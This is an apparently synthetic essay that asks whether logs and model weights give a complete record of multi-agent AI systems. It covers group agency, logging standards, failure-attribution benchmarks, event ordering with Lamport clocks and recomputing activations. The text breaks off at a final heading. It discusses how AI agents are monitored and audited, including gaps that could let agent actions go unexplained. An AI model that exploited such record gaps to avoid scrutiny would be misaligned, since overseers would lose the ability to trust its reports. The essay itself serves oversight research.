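# The limits of message logs and open weights as a record of multi-agent AI systems

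## The claim that everything in a multi-agent AI system can be inspected

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that affect one another through messages or through shared files, tools and markets. An AI agent is a language model (a program that continues text) running in a loop with instructions, a memory and tools. This lets it act over many steps, such as searching the web, editing a file or handing a job to another agent. Some of these systems have three agents, while Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, has more than two million, according to *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of collective intelligence among such agents.

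When a group of AI agents does something unexpected, an investigator can explain it in two ways. An individual-level explanation cites only single agents, their states and their interactions. A group-level explanation cites properties of the whole, such as a shared plan, a division of labour or a collective goal. Social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether the study of human groups needs group-level explanations. AI systems seem to change that argument because their internal states are much easier to inspect than people's.

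When a committee of three people turns down a loan, the minutes record the motions and the votes, but nobody has a way to record what each member was thinking. An investigator can ask the members, but people forget, and some of them lie. Lukes (1968) pointed out in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* that anyone can watch the procedure of a court, while a person's intentions are hidden.

If the three people are replaced with three AI agents, their operator can keep a log, a stored record of what the agents received, wrote and did. An operator who also holds the models' weights, the fixed numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output, can inspect the models themselves. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* explains why this makes artificial networks much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every artificial neuron, on as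 many inputs as they like, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. They can do something similar with whole agents. The software behind *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) archives the complete state of each large language model (LLM) agent during a simulation, so that researchers can test a copy without disturbing the original, which they could not do with a human committee member.

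Full inspectability is the strongest of several related claims. It holds that logs and weights together make everything relevant about a multi-agent system available to an investigator. *Superminds Test* describes the behaviour of agents on platforms like Moltbook as "fully observable" because the platform logs all their actions. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue that a collective of language-model agents "remains open to inspection" because the agents communicate in ordinary language, though they also grant that each agent is opaque inside and that its reports about itself can mislead. An older, related argument treats single models as white boxes, meaning devices whose workings are open to view. Belrose (2023) offered this "white box argument" in *AI pause will likely backfire* as a reason for optimism about getting AI systems to do what people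 intend.

### Individualism and group agents

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that social phenomena must be explained through individuals. Max Weber gave the classic statement of it in 1922, and the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins made it more precise in the 1950s. In Watkins's version, which Lukes quotes, every complex social event results from a particular configuration of individuals, with their dispositions, beliefs, resources and surroundings. Watkins calls an explanation of inflation by full employment only "half-way", because a "rock-bottom" explanation would deduce the inflation from statements about individuals and their relations to one another.

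Watkins's doctrine is about where explanation has to end. He thought half-way explanations had some value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* notes that they need not be meaningless or false. Lukes distinguishes the doctrine from the truism that groups consist of people, which doesn't imply anything about how to explain what groups do.

The main rival idea is the group agent, an organised collective that is itself an agent, over and above its members. The best-known account comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for an agent of any kind. It must have states that represent how things are (roughly, beliefs), have states that represent how it would like things to be (goals), and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. Firms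 and nation states plausibly qualify, but pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not. List also excludes workers on strike, because acting together is not enough. He argues that social scientists cannot make sense of some collectives without treating them as agents, and that needing a property to explain something gives provisional grounds for thinking the property is real.

The loan committee shows why it might be impossible to do without them. Suppose the committee votes on three questions: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether a steady income would make the loan safe, and whether the loan is safe. The pattern of votes below comes from *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021); the loan and the names are only illustrative.

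| | Income is steady | Steady income would make the loan safe | Loan is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To hold a coherent position, a committee therefore has to overrule a majority of its members on at least one question. List and Pettit conclude that such a group forms attitudes that can't be reduced to those of its members.

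Moen disagrees, because people vote strategically. If the committee votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, Ben can see that the loan will go through, and he can stop it by voting "no" on the steady income premise even though he believes it. Moen argues that we then have to look at Ben to understand the outcome, and that treating the committee as an agent with its own beliefs only hides what happened. But Ben's ballot looks the same whether or not he voted sincerely, and the evidence that would settle the question is in his head. If full inspectability is right, an investigator could look for the equivalent evidence inside an AI agent.

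### The argument in four steps

Put the individualist's rule together with the openness of AI systems and the following argument suggests itself.

1. Every event in a multi-agent system is an event in one of its agents or in their surroundings, meaning the files, tools and networks they use.
2. Logs contain every such event, or an investigator can compute it from the logs and the weights.
3. So an individual-level explanation of what the system does is complete.
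4. So group-level explanation is dispensable. It may be convenient shorthand, but it adds nothing.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no author seems to defend all four steps at full strength. Some come close to the second step but don't want to conclude the fourth. Najarro and colleagues, for example, want to study collective processes in their own right. The word "dispensable" comes from the philosophy of social science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* uses "dispensability debate" for the dispute over whether explanations can do without the group level.

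Step 1 is little more than Lukes's truism with AI agents in place of people. Step 3 has a respectable tradition behind it in agent-based modelling, which simulates many simple actors. Researchers in this field explain a social pattern by "growing" it. They specify the actors and their interactions, run the simulation and see whether the pattern appears. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reviews several classic cases, including one in which mild preferences about neighbours are enough to produce segregation.

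The closest support from actual language models comes from *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, where Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and answered yes or no to sharing it too. Separately, the researchers put the same question to single agents, 200 times for every combination of post, number of accounts followed and number that had shared. This gave a response function, f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. When the researchers put this function into an existing mathematical theory of cascades, it predicted how far posts would spread in the full simulations and where the tipping points lay. Watkins allowed a rock-bottom explanation to describe anonymous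 individuals by their typical dispositions alone, and f is such a disposition.

The prediction worked only when the measurement included the agent's local situation. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when they saw 2 of their 10 contacts share it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when they saw 20 of their 100 contacts share it, although the fraction is the same. Response functions that ignored the number of contacts predicted the cascades incorrectly. The agents were also very simple, with no memory and only the post and two numbers to go on. Baumann and Starnini say that agreement is to be expected for agents that decide only on what they are shown. Their result concerns prediction, and they do not argue against group agents.

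Other writers reject the conclusion. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay on agents that coordinated through a message board, holds that a single-agent explanation is "always incomplete" because one must also reconstruct the commitments, assignments and conventions that came from other agents. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti et al., 2026) holds that studying agents in isolation cannot fully explain collective phenomena. Both objections are fair against explanations that consider one agent at a time. They are weaker against the argument above, since an individual-level explanation can cite any number of agents and everything that passes between them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes somewhat further and suggests that multi-agent systems, like flocks of birds or markets, may have properties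 that an analysis of the individual agents does not explain well.

AI adds step 2 to this old dispute. Watkins never supposed that anyone could record the beliefs of everyone in an economy, and his rock-bottom explanations were a goal. Students of human groups have always had the practical excuse that they could not see inside the members, so they talked about firms and committees as wholes. Under step 2, that excuse no longer holds for AI systems. Step 2 is also the only step that is a factual claim about the systems people build and run today, and it is the one tested below.

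### One step of one agent

An invented example illustrates what step 2 demands. A company asks a team of three agents whether a battery cell meets a fire-safety standard. The planner splits up the job and writes instructions for the other two. The researcher looks for test reports and puts its findings in a shared file. The checker reads the draft and either approves it or sends it back. The team reports that the cell passes, but the test report covers an older version of the cell.

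At the individual level, the researcher mistook the old report for the current one. The planner had told the checker only that every claim should have a citation, and the checker found one. At the group level, the division of labour left no agent responsible for matching the report to the product. The argument implies that an investigator could get everything in the group-level account from the individual-level account, and could get the individual-level account from the logs and weights.

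Consider the moment when the checker approves. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when a set of agents counts as a single agent, and they build on causal models in which each variable is a function of the variables that feed into it plus a noise term of its own. The same form suits a single step of a single agent:

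$$h = F_W(x), \qquad p = G_W(h), \qquad y = S(p, u)$$

Here x is the context, all the text the model receives at that step: the planner's instructions, the draft, any tool results, and the part of its reply the checker has already written. The model uses its weights, W, to turn x into activations, h, the numbers it computes while processing this particular text, also called its internal or hidden state. It uses h to compute p, which assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Sampling then picks one token, y, at random according to those probabilities, using a random number, u.

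Suppose p gives 0.70 to "approved", 0.25 to "revise" and 0.05 to all other tokens together. The sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks "approved" if u is below 0.70, "revise" if it is between 0.70 and 0.95, and another token otherwise. If u is 0.42, the checker writes "approved" and the error goes out to the client, but if u is 0.81, it writes "revise". The weights, the preceding text and the activations are identical in both cases.

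Each new token joins the context and the whole computation runs again, so a message of 200 tokens takes 200 steps. The complete message then enters the planner's context and becomes part of x there. Agents influence each other through these messages and through the traces they leave in shared files and tools. Many models also write text to themselves, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model samples these tokens in the same way and adds them to its own context, but other agents often never receive them.

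An ordinary log keeps only some of this.

| Quantity | What it is for the checker | Does an ordinary log keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| x | Instructions, draft, tool results, its own reply so far | Mostly |
| h | Activations computed from that text | No |
| p | Probabilities of "approved", "revise" and the rest | Rarely |
| u | The random number that picks the token | No |
| y | The token it writes | Yes in messages and tool calls; in the chain of thought, it varies |

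*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists the data that an investigator of such a system can observe: the agents' actions, the messages between them, and the memory, plans and reasoning that exist as readable text. The list also includes analysis of a model's internals, but only for people who have the weights. It does not include the token probabilities or the random draws used in sampling.

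### Recorded, recoverable, understood

Step 2 also counts whatever an investigator can compute, so the absence of h from the log does not yet refute it. Access to a fact comes in three grades. A fact is recorded if someone stored it, recoverable if someone can compute it from what is stored, and understood if someone has grasped it in terms they can use. In the battery case, the word "approved" is recorded. The activations behind it are not, but anyone with the exact context and the weights can try to recompute them by running the model on that context again. A person who studies the context and the weights may or may not come to understand why the checker accepted an outdated test report.

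A complete record of what an agent did may not explain why it did it. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that runs an agent in an isolated environment and records its system calls and network traffic. The tool captures every program started, every file opened and every outside computer contacted, even when the agent has handed the work to a script. This is valuable because an agent can pass every test of its final output and still have done things unrelated to the task. But the record is complete only at the boundary between the agent and the machine. It would show that the checker opened the researcher's file, but not what the checker made of it. Spreading the work over several agents adds a further difficulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that even where each agent's actions are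 logged and legible, the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across several agents' contexts, and no single log contains all of it.

The meaning of step 2 depends on which grade it refers to. If it means that everything is recorded, it is false, as the table shows. If it means that everything is recorded or recoverable, it is a serious claim, and whether it is true depends on how much of x the log contains, who has the weights and what became of u. But step 3 is about explanation, and an explanation is something a person can follow. A disk holding every activation of all three agents would not, by itself, enable the company to understand why it got the wrong answer about its battery. An individualist could reply that the explanation is on the disk whether or not anybody has read it. But then the logs and weights add nothing to the argument, since Watkins could have said the same about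 the brains of the loan committee.

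## What the logs of agent teams record and omit

To recompute the checker's activations, an investigator needs x, the exact text the checker received, which many logs don't contain. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), the raw log of a run typically contains the agent's actions, its tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, an identifier for each call, and details that vary with the software. Their method turns such a log into a readable account of what the agent did. They assume that the log contains enough to reconstruct the agent's behaviour, which is often untrue for teams of agents.

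### Common fields and rare ones

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and compares how the logging tools among them work. Most tools capture individual calls to models and other software, along with their inputs, results, timing and cost. Fewer capture the reasons an agent gave for an action or the permissions under which it acted. The survey covers research tools, so it is a better guide to what developers can record than to what companies actually record.

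Tools also capture the interactions between agents less consistently than each agent's own work. A log must record which agent passed what to whom, as well as what each agent did. Otherwise, it could contain every call that the planner and the checker made and still not connect the planner's instruction to the checker's approval.

What a log records depends partly on where the logging tool runs. A tool built into the agent's software has access to the agent's plan and state, but it depends on that software. A tool that runs outside the software, such as AgentSight, monitors the agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the machine. It can catch actions that the software never reported, but it has less information about which agent took them and why. Only a few tools combine both approaches.

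Default settings narrow the record further. Several agent-logging tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what the record of a single model call should contain.

| Item | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, name of the provider | Required |
| Model that the caller asked for | Required if available |
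| Random seed | Required if the request includes one |
| Model that actually answered | Recommended |
| Temperature and similar settings, token counts | Recommended |
| Messages sent to the model | Opt-in |
| Messages the model returned | Opt-in |
| System instructions | Opt-in |
| Definitions of the available tools | Opt-in |

Under these defaults, the checker's last call might be recorded as a chat request to a named model, with 6,200 tokens in, 40 tokens out and a normal finish. The record would include neither the draft nor the word "approved". An operator has to switch on content capture to get even the ordinary log described earlier, and the conventions still allow logging tools to filter or shorten the messages. The conventions are marked "Development", so they may change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now links to a separate repository for the current text.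 Content capture is still opt-in there, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry.

Even a complete record of every model call omits some facts, such as the state of a shared file when an agent read it. If the researcher later overwrites the findings file, the disk holds only the last version. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models a team as a set of agents with a shared memory and an append-only log of operations, in which software can add entries but never change them. An investigator can work out what any part of the memory contained at any point by finding the most recent earlier write in the log. The model is idealised and does not directly mirror any deployed system, and this reconstruction works only if every write goes through the log.

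An agent's memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next, raises a similar problem. Suppose the checker has a note that says "check citations", and last week it shortened that note from "check citations and product versions". The full input for today's run would include the note but not the edit that explains the mistake, because the edit happened in a different run. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) include memory events among the things that need to be transparent, and conclude that the literature pays too little attention to what developers should record and how anyone could verify the records.

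The messages alone may not show whether the checker had permission to open the original test report, which affects where the fault lies. If it had no access, its approval points to a fault in how the company set up the team. If it had access and never opened the report, the fault looks more like the checker's.

Even the model's name may not identify its weights. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that commercial models change while their version identifier stays the same. It also cites a review of 85 software engineering papers about language models. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Incomplete materials and random variation probably account for much of this. Still,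 an investigator who reruns a checker six months later can't assume that its model is unchanged.

Developers could fix most of these omissions in future runs, but not in past ones. Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded. Some tools infer what is missing. Watson, for example, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. That may be useful for debugging, but the result is a hypothesis and shouldn't go into the record as something the agent wrote.

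### What fuller logs repair

The Who&When benchmark gives some idea of how much the missing fields matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tested three automated methods for identifying both. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

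Those logs contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from Who&When and judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them from outputs alone. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure what full traces would add.

The benchmark consists of 220 failed runs, out of 380 in total, by three systems on public test tasks such as researching a question on the web or fixing a software bug. Of these failures, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, which is a single coding agent, though the benchmark treats its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. A program placed between each system and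 its language model copied every request and response, so each step in a trace includes the complete input as well as the output and any available tool results. The traces also come with the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

The task is to name the decisive step and the agent that acted at that step. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step, t*, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

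$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ ends in failure}\,\}$$

An early mistake is not decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. In the battery case, the blame would pass from the researcher to the checker if the checker was supposed to make sure the report matched the product. But the planner told the checker only to look for citations, so careful people could disagree about whether the checker was responsible.

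Three human annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems, independently labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, and at first they disagreed on some. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed on the labels.

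For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the investigator. It could list the outputs of all steps and open any step's input and output. It also had the correct answer to the original task, or the results of the software tests.

| What GPT-4o could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
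| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full traces | 66% | 30% |
| Full traces and re-execution | 67% | 33% |

Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues correctly report this as a 76% improvement, but the starting accuracy was low. Adding inputs and metadata together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because it is hard to judge what an agent did with its input without knowing its job. Outputs alone give only the order in which agents wrote things, but with the inputs, an investigator can distinguish a checker that ignored the version number from one that never received it.

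Re-execution improved identification of the faulty step by another three points and of the agent responsible by less than one. GPT-4o proposed up to three steps where the error might have occurred and described what each should have produced. For each one, the software replayed the run up to that step, altered the input to steer the agent away from the error, and followed the next three steps. Chen and colleagues didn't run the tasks to the end, because the longer a re-run continues, the more it varies for unrelated reasons. So the procedure tests whether behaviour improves over those three steps, but not whether the whole task would have succeeded.

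Even with all this, GPT-4o chose the wrong step two times out of three. Current models are far stronger, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the problem itself, because a bad plan can look reasonable until something goes wrong much later. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% for failures in the last third of a run but only 8% for failures in the first third. When GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer, its step accuracy on full traces fell from 30% to 26%.

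Even a complete log of a run can only suggest which step was decisive, because the definition of t* refers to every feasible continuation, and all but one of those never happened. Wang and colleagues argue that investigators have to change the suspected cause and run the system again to find out whether it affected the outcome. They also recommend that evaluations allow for several responsible parties, or for cases with no clear answer. TraceElephant requires exactly one culprit. If the real fault in the battery case was that nobody had the job of matching the report to the product, the closest answer it allows is probably "the planner".

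### Putting separate logs in order

In TraceElephant's systems, exactly one component acts at a time, so every step has a place in a single sequence. In many other agent teams, several agents act at once. When those agents run on different machines, each machine keeps its own log, timestamped by its own clock, and an investigator has to merge the logs afterwards.

Suppose the researcher notices the mistake and sends the checker a warning that the test report covers the old cell. The checker receives the warning and approves the draft anyway. The checker's clock is half a second slow, and the events are only a tenth of a second apart.

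| Event | Actual time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher sends the warning | 12.0 s | 12.0 s |
| Checker receives the warning | 12.1 s | 11.6 s |
| Checker approves the draft | 12.2 s | 11.7 s |

The checker had already received the researcher's warning when it approved the draft. But if the investigator sorts the merged log by timestamp, the approval appears to come 0.3 seconds before the researcher sent the warning, and the checker wrongly looks blameless.

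*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for such systems, recommends treating each timestamp t as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the possible clock error. The order of two events can be determined from their timestamps only if the intervals don't overlap. With an ε of half a second, the warning falls between 11.5 and 12.5 and the approval between 11.2 and 12.2. These intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the timestamps which came first.

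The classic solution is to order events by their connections. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b. It is the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

1. Within a single process, each event happened before all the later ones.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. The relation carries along a chain: whenever a → b and b → c, it is also true that a → c.

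Each agent counts as a process here. Sending the warning happened before receiving it (rule 2), and receiving it happened before the approval (rule 1), because the checker's own log contains both the receipt and the approval. Sending the warning therefore happened before the approval (rule 3), regardless of the clock times. This inference requires the checker's log to include the receipt. If the log contains only the checker's outputs, as in Who&When, nothing connects the warning in the sender's log to the approval in the checker's.

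The relation leaves some events unordered. If neither a → b nor b → a holds, Lamport calls the two events concurrent. Suppose the researcher makes a private note just after it sends the warning. No chain of messages connects the note to the checker's approval in either direction, so the two are concurrent. Any order an investigator gives them is arbitrary, but this matters less than it might seem, because neither event could have influenced the other. Even when a → b holds, it means only that a could have influenced b. The checker may have received the warning and ignored it.

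Software can record this ordering while it runs. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number. If the researcher sends the warning at 7 and the checker's counter stands at 3, the checker receives the warning at 8 and approves at 9. Whenever a → b, a has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't show that a → b. The researcher's private note also gets 8, which is lower than the approval's 9, although the note and the approval are concurrent.

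Vector clocks remove this ambiguity by keeping one counter per process. *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) explains that one event's vector is smaller than another's exactly when the first event happened before the second. The approval's vector is (7, 5) and the private note's is (8, 0), with the researcher's count written first. Neither vector is smaller in both places, so the events are concurrent. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies the method to AI agents by attaching a vector clock to every message.

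Missing order can therefore mostly be repaired, provided that someone logs every channel through which the agents influence each other. A shared file can easily break that condition. If the researcher corrects the file and the checker then reads it, information has passed between them without a message, and an investigator who has only the messages would wrongly call the two events concurrent. To recover their order, the reads and writes would have to carry counters too.

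### Logs with different owners

So far one company has owned all three agents, but a testing firm could run the researcher while the battery maker runs the planner and the checker. The two firms might connect their agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that Google released the protocol in April 2025, that version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and that more than 150 organisations support it.

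A2A's designers treat the agent at the other end as opaque. The caller receives a card describing what the agent can do, a task identifier, updates as the task moves between states such as "working" and "completed", the messages, and the finished product. It does not receive the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. An early version (0.2.1) of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that agents should be able to work together "without needing access to each other's internal state". A later text of the specification keeps "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle, and Ghumare describes the same assumption in version 1.0.

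The battery maker's log would therefore show that it submitted a task and got back a finding about a test report. The testing firm's log would include the search that found the old report, if that firm had switched on content capture. If the researcher runs on a commercial model, a third company may hold other parts of the record, such as the exact version of the weights that produced the answer and any reasoning text that the company withholds from customers.

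Firms could still assemble the complete record. A2A doesn't require them to expose their agents' internals, but they can share logs, and a contract could oblige them to. They can also route work through a shared gateway. Wang and colleagues describe one between agents and outside tools that records who delegated each action and with what authorisation. But the gateway records only what passes through it, and vector clocks would need both firms to attach them to their messages. A court or regulator might be able to compel disclosure after an accident, but only of what the firms had recorded and kept.

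Firms have privacy and commercial reasons to keep less. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Chen and colleagues add that full traces can expose proprietary logic. They removed file paths and possible personal identifiers from their own traces, even though the traces came from public test tasks. Wang and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a study of privacy in multi-agent systems, as evidence that messages between agents can expose sensitive information even when the final output does not. Privacy officers may therefore want to delete the messages that would be most useful to an investigator.

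Raza and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act introduces logging duties for high-risk systems, which have not yet taken effect. They also note that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits how long organisations may keep personal data and sometimes requires them to delete it. A company could comply with both laws and still have no text left to examine when someone discovers the battery error two years later.

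One compromise is to delete the text and keep a hash of it, a short code computed from the content. Raza and colleagues include hashes of the evidence in the standard record they propose for agents. If the testing firm still has its copy of the report, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the document the checker read. If no copy survives, the hash doesn't help, because nobody can reconstruct the document from it.

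## Recomputing internal states from text and weights

An investigator who has a model's weights can recompute its activations from the text it processed. It may therefore not matter that the logs omit the activations, which gives defenders of full inspectability a good reply to this gap in the record.

### From tokens to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out the calculation in full. In outline:

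1. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, which is part of the weights.
2. In each layer, it multiplies every token's vector by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It also rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position.
3. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It averages the values in those proportions and adds the result to the token's vector. This step is called attention, and it is the only one in which information moves between tokens.
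4. A small network then processes each vector separately and adds its own output. The new vectors go on to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by one more matrix and converts the result into p, the probabilities for the next token.

Write h with subscript t and superscript ℓ for the vector of token t after ℓ layers. Then

$$h_t^{(0)} = E[x_t], \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = \Phi_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \ldots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

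where E is the lookup table and Φ stands for steps 2 to 4 in one layer, with the weights fixed. The starting vectors depend only on the tokens, and each layer depends only on the one before it. So every vector in the model is a function of the tokens and the weights. The random number u comes in only after the model has computed p.

An investigator doesn't need to reproduce the original random draws, because the log already contains the tokens they produced. If the checker read 6,200 tokens and wrote 40, the investigator runs the model on all 6,240. The internal state at each token doesn't depend on later tokens, so one pass recovers the states behind every word the checker wrote. Using the logged text also prevents small differences from growing. *LLM-42* (2026), a study of how to make model output repeatable, found that repeated runs diverge mainly after the first token that differs. When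 the text is fixed, the remaining differences come from rounding, because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

The investigator can also compute p from the recovered states. The battery team's log might contain only the word "approved", but the recomputation would show that the checker assigned "revise" a probability of 0.25. The investigator could then correct the version number in the draft, run the model again and see how much that probability changes.

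Qasim and colleagues tested a closely related claim by removing the key-value (KV) cache from six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. The software that runs a model normally uses this cache to save time by storing the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Without it, each model had to recompute everything from scratch. The models always chose the most probable token, and the 30 tokens they produced were identical with and without the cache. In layers that use only a limited window of text, recomputing the keys also requires each token's position within the window.

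### Seventeen bits and 131,000 bits

A model's internal states take up far more bits than the text, which can make it hard to believe that the text and weights are enough to recompute them. Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, has 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A single token therefore carries at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, while its vector in one layer occupies 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number.

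Researchers who want agents to communicate without text often compare how much information a token and a vector can hold. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such work, gives 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a vector. The vector encodes the alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was, and Liu writes that all this is "lost the moment we sample a single token".

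It is lost to an agent that receives only the token. The planner gets the word "approved" and has no access to the 0.25 for "revise". But an investigator who holds the checker's whole context is in a different position, because 131,072 bits is the size of the container and says little about how much the container holds. The 6,200 tokens that the checker read carry at most 17 bits each, or about 105,000 bits together. Since the vector follows from those tokens and the known weights, it can't contain more information about this run than they do. Neither can the vectors for all 6,200 tokens in all 80 layers, which would occupy 65 billion bits. In the notation of information theory, and ignoring rounding,

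$$H(h \mid x, W) = 0$$

which means that no uncertainty about the activations h remains once the context x and the weights W are known. A chess game is similar. Photographs of the board after every move take up far more space than the list of moves, but someone who knows the rules can reconstruct every position from the list.

Storing the activations is possible but rarely sensible. Storing one 16-bit vector per layer for Llama 3.3 70B takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. The table gives the totals for a million tokens for this model and the much smaller Gemma 3-4B. The Gemma figures use the dimensions Qasim and colleagues report.

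| Stored for a million tokens | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens themselves | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| One vector per token | 16 GB | 5 GB |
| Keys and values in all layers | 328 GB | 139 GB |
| One vector per token in every layer | 1.3 TB | 174 GB |

The last row leaves out the intermediate results inside each layer, which would add several times as much data. A company could save 1.3 terabytes to one disk after a serious accident, but it is unlikely to do so for every million tokens its agents process when it could recompute the same data from two megabytes of text and a copy of the weights. Recomputing can also be faster than reading from storage. Qasim and colleagues recomputed keys and values for 500 tokens from stored vectors in 0.2 to 0.3 times the time it took to read saved ones.

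### What the investigator must have

The recomputation gives the right answer only under certain conditions:

- **Every token.** This includes the model's private reasoning as well as its messages to others.
- **The exact prompt.** This includes the system instructions, the definitions of the tools and the formatting markers that software inserts between messages.
- **Every edit to the context.** Agent software often shortens or summarises old messages to save space, and may drop earlier reasoning between turns. The investigator has to know what it removed and when.
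- **The same weights.** The model's name alone doesn't establish this.
- **A similar numerical format.** Operators often run models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and a 16-bit copy will compute somewhat different activations.

Small omissions matter because each vector depends on all the earlier tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never lead to the same final vector. A log that lacks one sentence will therefore yield the activations of a slightly different run. The difference may usually be harmless. But suppose the battery team's software removed the first page of the test report, which contained the version number, before passing the rest to the checker. If the log contains the whole report, the recomputed activations will be those of a checker that had received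 the version number, and the investigator may blame the checker for ignoring something it never received.

Investigators can sometimes test whether the conditions hold. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares its predictions with the tokens in the log. It could almost perfectly distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens of output. A second version stores a compact fingerprint of the activations during the run, which an operator could keep instead of terabytes of activations and later use to check a recomputation. Neither version would recover the missing text. Exact agreement is a stricter requirement. *Vosti* (2026), a design for repeatable model serving, explains that it depends on controlling both the arithmetic and the software that schedules requests, because either can alter results.

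A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can meet all of these conditions if it plans ahead. It has the weights, it controls the software that edits the context, and it can save every token. A company that rents a model over the internet can log its prompts and edits, but it doesn't have the weights and may never receive the model's private reasoning. The provider has the weights and receives the full context with each request, but it can recompute an old run only if it has kept both the text and the model version that served it. Regulators and outside researchers need one of these parties to cooperate.

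When different firms own the agents, perhaps nobody can recompute the whole team's activations, though each firm could recompute those of its own agents or ask its provider to. These obstacles concern ownership and record-keeping, so an operator with complete records and the weights can still recover the activations.

### Running the calculation backwards

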